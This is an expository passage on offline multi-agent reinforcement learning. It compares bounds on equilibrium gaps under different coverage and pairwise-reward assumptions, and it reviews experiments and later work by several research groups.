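Since the divergence starts at zero, it never exceeds 1/(2λ), regardless of the number of rounds. Using this bound in the same proof reduces the growth of M from 1/gap⁵ to 1/gap³ for pairwise contextual games, and from 1/gap⁸ to 1/gap⁴ for Markov games.

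If C_sin is finite, the penalty towards the data is not even necessary. Every joint policy that the agents could reach then has a density ratio of at most C_sin for each agent. By the transfer bound for pairwise rewards, the error in an agent's expected reward is at most C_sin × √(N × ε), both for the mixture and for any deviation from it. A no-regret method without the first penalty therefore satisfies

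gap(π̂) ≤ 2 × C_sin × √(N × ε) + optimisation error

More rounds reduce the optimisation error without more data, so M grows only as 1/gap², and as C_sin² in the coverage. The penalty keeps the guarantee useful when some actions are rare or missing.

Cui and Du's bound also grows as 1/gap² and holds for rewards of any rank, but it contains the unilateral coefficient. The table below compares the bounds for uniform data, binary actions and a target gap of 0.1. It assumes a deterministic equilibrium for Cui and Du's bound, and H = C_S = 1 for the Markov bound. The last two columns omit logarithms and unspecified constants, so only large differences are meaningful.

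| Guarantee | Growth of M | Records, 10 agents | Records, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, Markov theorem | 1/gap⁸ | 20 billion | 80 billion |
| Pairwise, contextual theorem | 1/gap⁵ | 20 million | 80 million |
| Pairwise, contextual, tighter limit on divergence | 1/gap³ | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Pairwise, contextual, no penalty towards the data | 1/gap² | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Any reward, Cui and Du | 1/gap² | 2 million | 4.2 billion |

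Cui and Du's bound requires less data than the published bound for pairwise contextual games when there are ten agents, but about 50 times as much when there are twenty.

Zhan and colleagues describe their coverage condition as weaker than unilateral coverage, and in a contextual game with independent behaviour policies, C_sin is never larger than the unilateral coefficient. But a finite C_sin means that every joint action has a positive probability in the data, whereas unilateral coverage allows data in which two agents never depart from the equilibrium at once. For example, if ten agents play a deterministic equilibrium and one at a time explores, the unilateral coefficient is only 20. Such data violate the independence condition and contain no information about how two departures combine.

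### What the theorems assume

The agents' actions in the data must be independent given the context, and in Markov games their recorded local states must be independent too. Correlation can hide errors that the density ratios do not reveal, as the example of two agents that agree 99 per cent of the time showed.

The condition on transitions excludes many games. The paper mentions sensor coverage, autonomous vehicles and robotics as applications. A robot that moves freely meets the condition even if its reward depends on where the others are, but a car that has to stop behind another car does not. The condition also fails in Overcooked, where one cook can take an ingredient that another needs. Without the condition, each agent's transitions would change whenever the others changed their policies, which makes no-regret methods hard to design even if the whole game is known.

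Covering every single-agent policy can also require a large C_S in long episodes, because the penalty restricts how an agent acts in each state but not which states it reaches. Suppose an agent reaches a certain state only by playing action 1 ten times in a row, and the behaviour policy plays action 1 half the time. Always playing action 1 has a chi-squared divergence of only 1 from the behaviour policy at each step, but it reaches that state 1,024 times as often. If the recorded states come from the behaviour policy, C_S is at least 1,024. C_S can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps, though not with the number of agents.

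The theorems assume numerical rewards. In contextual games, comparisons can replace them if each agent has its own labels and each comparison is between two joint actions in the same context. If the two joint actions are drawn independently from the data, ε_pair is twice the variance of the reward model's error within a context. Subtracting the average error in each context from the reward model therefore leaves a training error of ε_pair/2. This shift changes neither the policy updates nor the equilibrium gap, so the bound holds with ε_pair/2 in place of ε. The limit on ε_pair still contains the factor κ², which grows exponentially with the reward range. In Markov games, labeling whole trajectories would add the difficulty of dividing each total reward among the trajectory's steps.

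### An experiment with 50 agents

Zhan and colleagues tested the approach in a one-step game with 50 agents, each of which chooses a number between −1 and 1. Agent i's reward is aᵢ × (a₁ + … + a₅₀)/√50, which is a sum of pairwise terms, plus uniform noise. The agents in the data choose uniformly at random, and the number of records is 500 times the largest possible noise.

The experiment compared three neural-network reward models. The first takes all 50 actions as input and can represent any reward. The second adds up 50 small networks, each of which takes agent i's action and one agent's action. The third uses only agent i's own action. The first two had similar numbers of parameters. The experiment trained the policies with TD3+BC instead of the updates in the theorem. TD3+BC is an existing algorithm that takes gradient steps and penalises squared distance from the recorded actions.

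Over ten trials, the pairwise model led to the smallest equilibrium gap by a clear margin, and the own-action model led to the largest. The own-action model did worst because it predicts the same reward for −1 and 1, while the true reward also depends on which side the other agents choose. Its predictions are the same because the other agents' actions average zero in the data, so an agent's average reward depends on its own action only through aᵢ². If 30 agents settle on 1 and 20 on −1, an agent in the minority could gain 22 by switching, on the paper's scale for the gap, which omits the factor 1/√50. If all 50 choose the same side, no agent can gain by switching.

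Own-action models are common in online cooperative learning, where the learner can keep collecting data and refit the model as the other agents change. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot do this.

In a second environment, the true reward was aᵢ² plus noise. The own-action and pairwise models did well, and only the joint-action model did badly. Setting the rank slightly too high therefore did far less harm than setting it too low.

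The paper plots these results but does not tabulate the values. Both tasks are synthetic and meet the theory's main conditions by design, since the data are independent and uniform and the true reward has a known low rank. The experiment uses only one number of agents, so it cannot show how the gap grows with N, and it does not test the predicted rates.

### Later work

The iterative algorithm of Chen and Zhang uses nearly the same loop with a KL penalty and no assumption about rank. Its statistical error in the penalised game is of order

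N × √(exp(ηN) × C_ref × log(|R|/δ) / M)

where 1/η is now the weight of the penalty. This has a better rate in M than Zhan and colleagues' bound, but an exponential factor in N. The two ideas can be combined. The factor exp(ηN) allows for changes in all N agents' policies, but each term of a pairwise reward involves only two agents. If the reference policy generated the data, N × exp(2η) can therefore replace exp(ηN). For 50 agents and η = 1, this reduces the factor from about 5 × 10²¹ to 369.

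Jin and Montana (2025), in *Partial Action Replacement*, relax the conditions on independence and transitions. They study cooperative games in which all agents share a reward and the next state may depend on everyone's actions. When their algorithm estimates the value of the next step, it replaces the recorded actions of only some agents with actions from the learned policies. It tries different numbers of replacements and gives more weight to those on which an ensemble of ten networks agrees. Their bound on the error in a policy's estimated value contains

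(4γ/(1 − γ)²) × (the sum of all agents' changes in policy + κ_corr)

The changes are total variation distances. κ_corr is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the joint behaviour policy and the product of the agents' separate behaviour policies. The term grows linearly with the number of agents that change, and correlation only adds to it.

This does not remove the exponential problem, because the bound also contains the largest error of the learned Q-function over all states and joint actions. If a joint action is missing from the data, the data do not limit that error. The linear term can also be too large to be useful. With γ = 0.9 its multiplier is 360, while a value estimate in the allowed range can be off by at most 20. For the two agents that agree 99 per cent of the time, κ_corr is 0.49, which alone adds 176 to the bound.

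Jin and Montana's experiments are more encouraging. They used four simulated tasks with four datasets each, and their method had the highest average score on 10 of the 16 datasets, including all eight that came from random agents or from a mixture of training stages. In one task with random data, it scored 94, compared with 68 for the next-best method. Other methods did better on expert data, where agents coordinate closely. This fits the idea that changing a few actions at a time works best when the agents acted independently, but the scores measure team reward, not equilibrium gaps.

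*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learner usually cannot confirm from a fixed dataset that it has found an equilibrium. Its method builds a set of policies by repeatedly adding responses to the existing ones, and favours solutions that are more likely to have a small gap given the uncertainty about the game. In experiments, its solutions had smaller gaps than those of earlier offline methods.

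Wang and colleagues, whose method selects K from the log, also compute an upper limit on the gap of the policy they return. This limit is the sum of the gap predicted by the learned rewards and limits on the prediction error for that policy and for deviations from it. It holds with high probability even if the chosen K is wrong. In their main tests with three agents, the median limit was 0.27, almost half the range of possible payoffs, and the true gap was typically about 28 per cent of the limit. Every limit was above 0.05. When the noise varied between joint actions, the median limit rose to 0.40.
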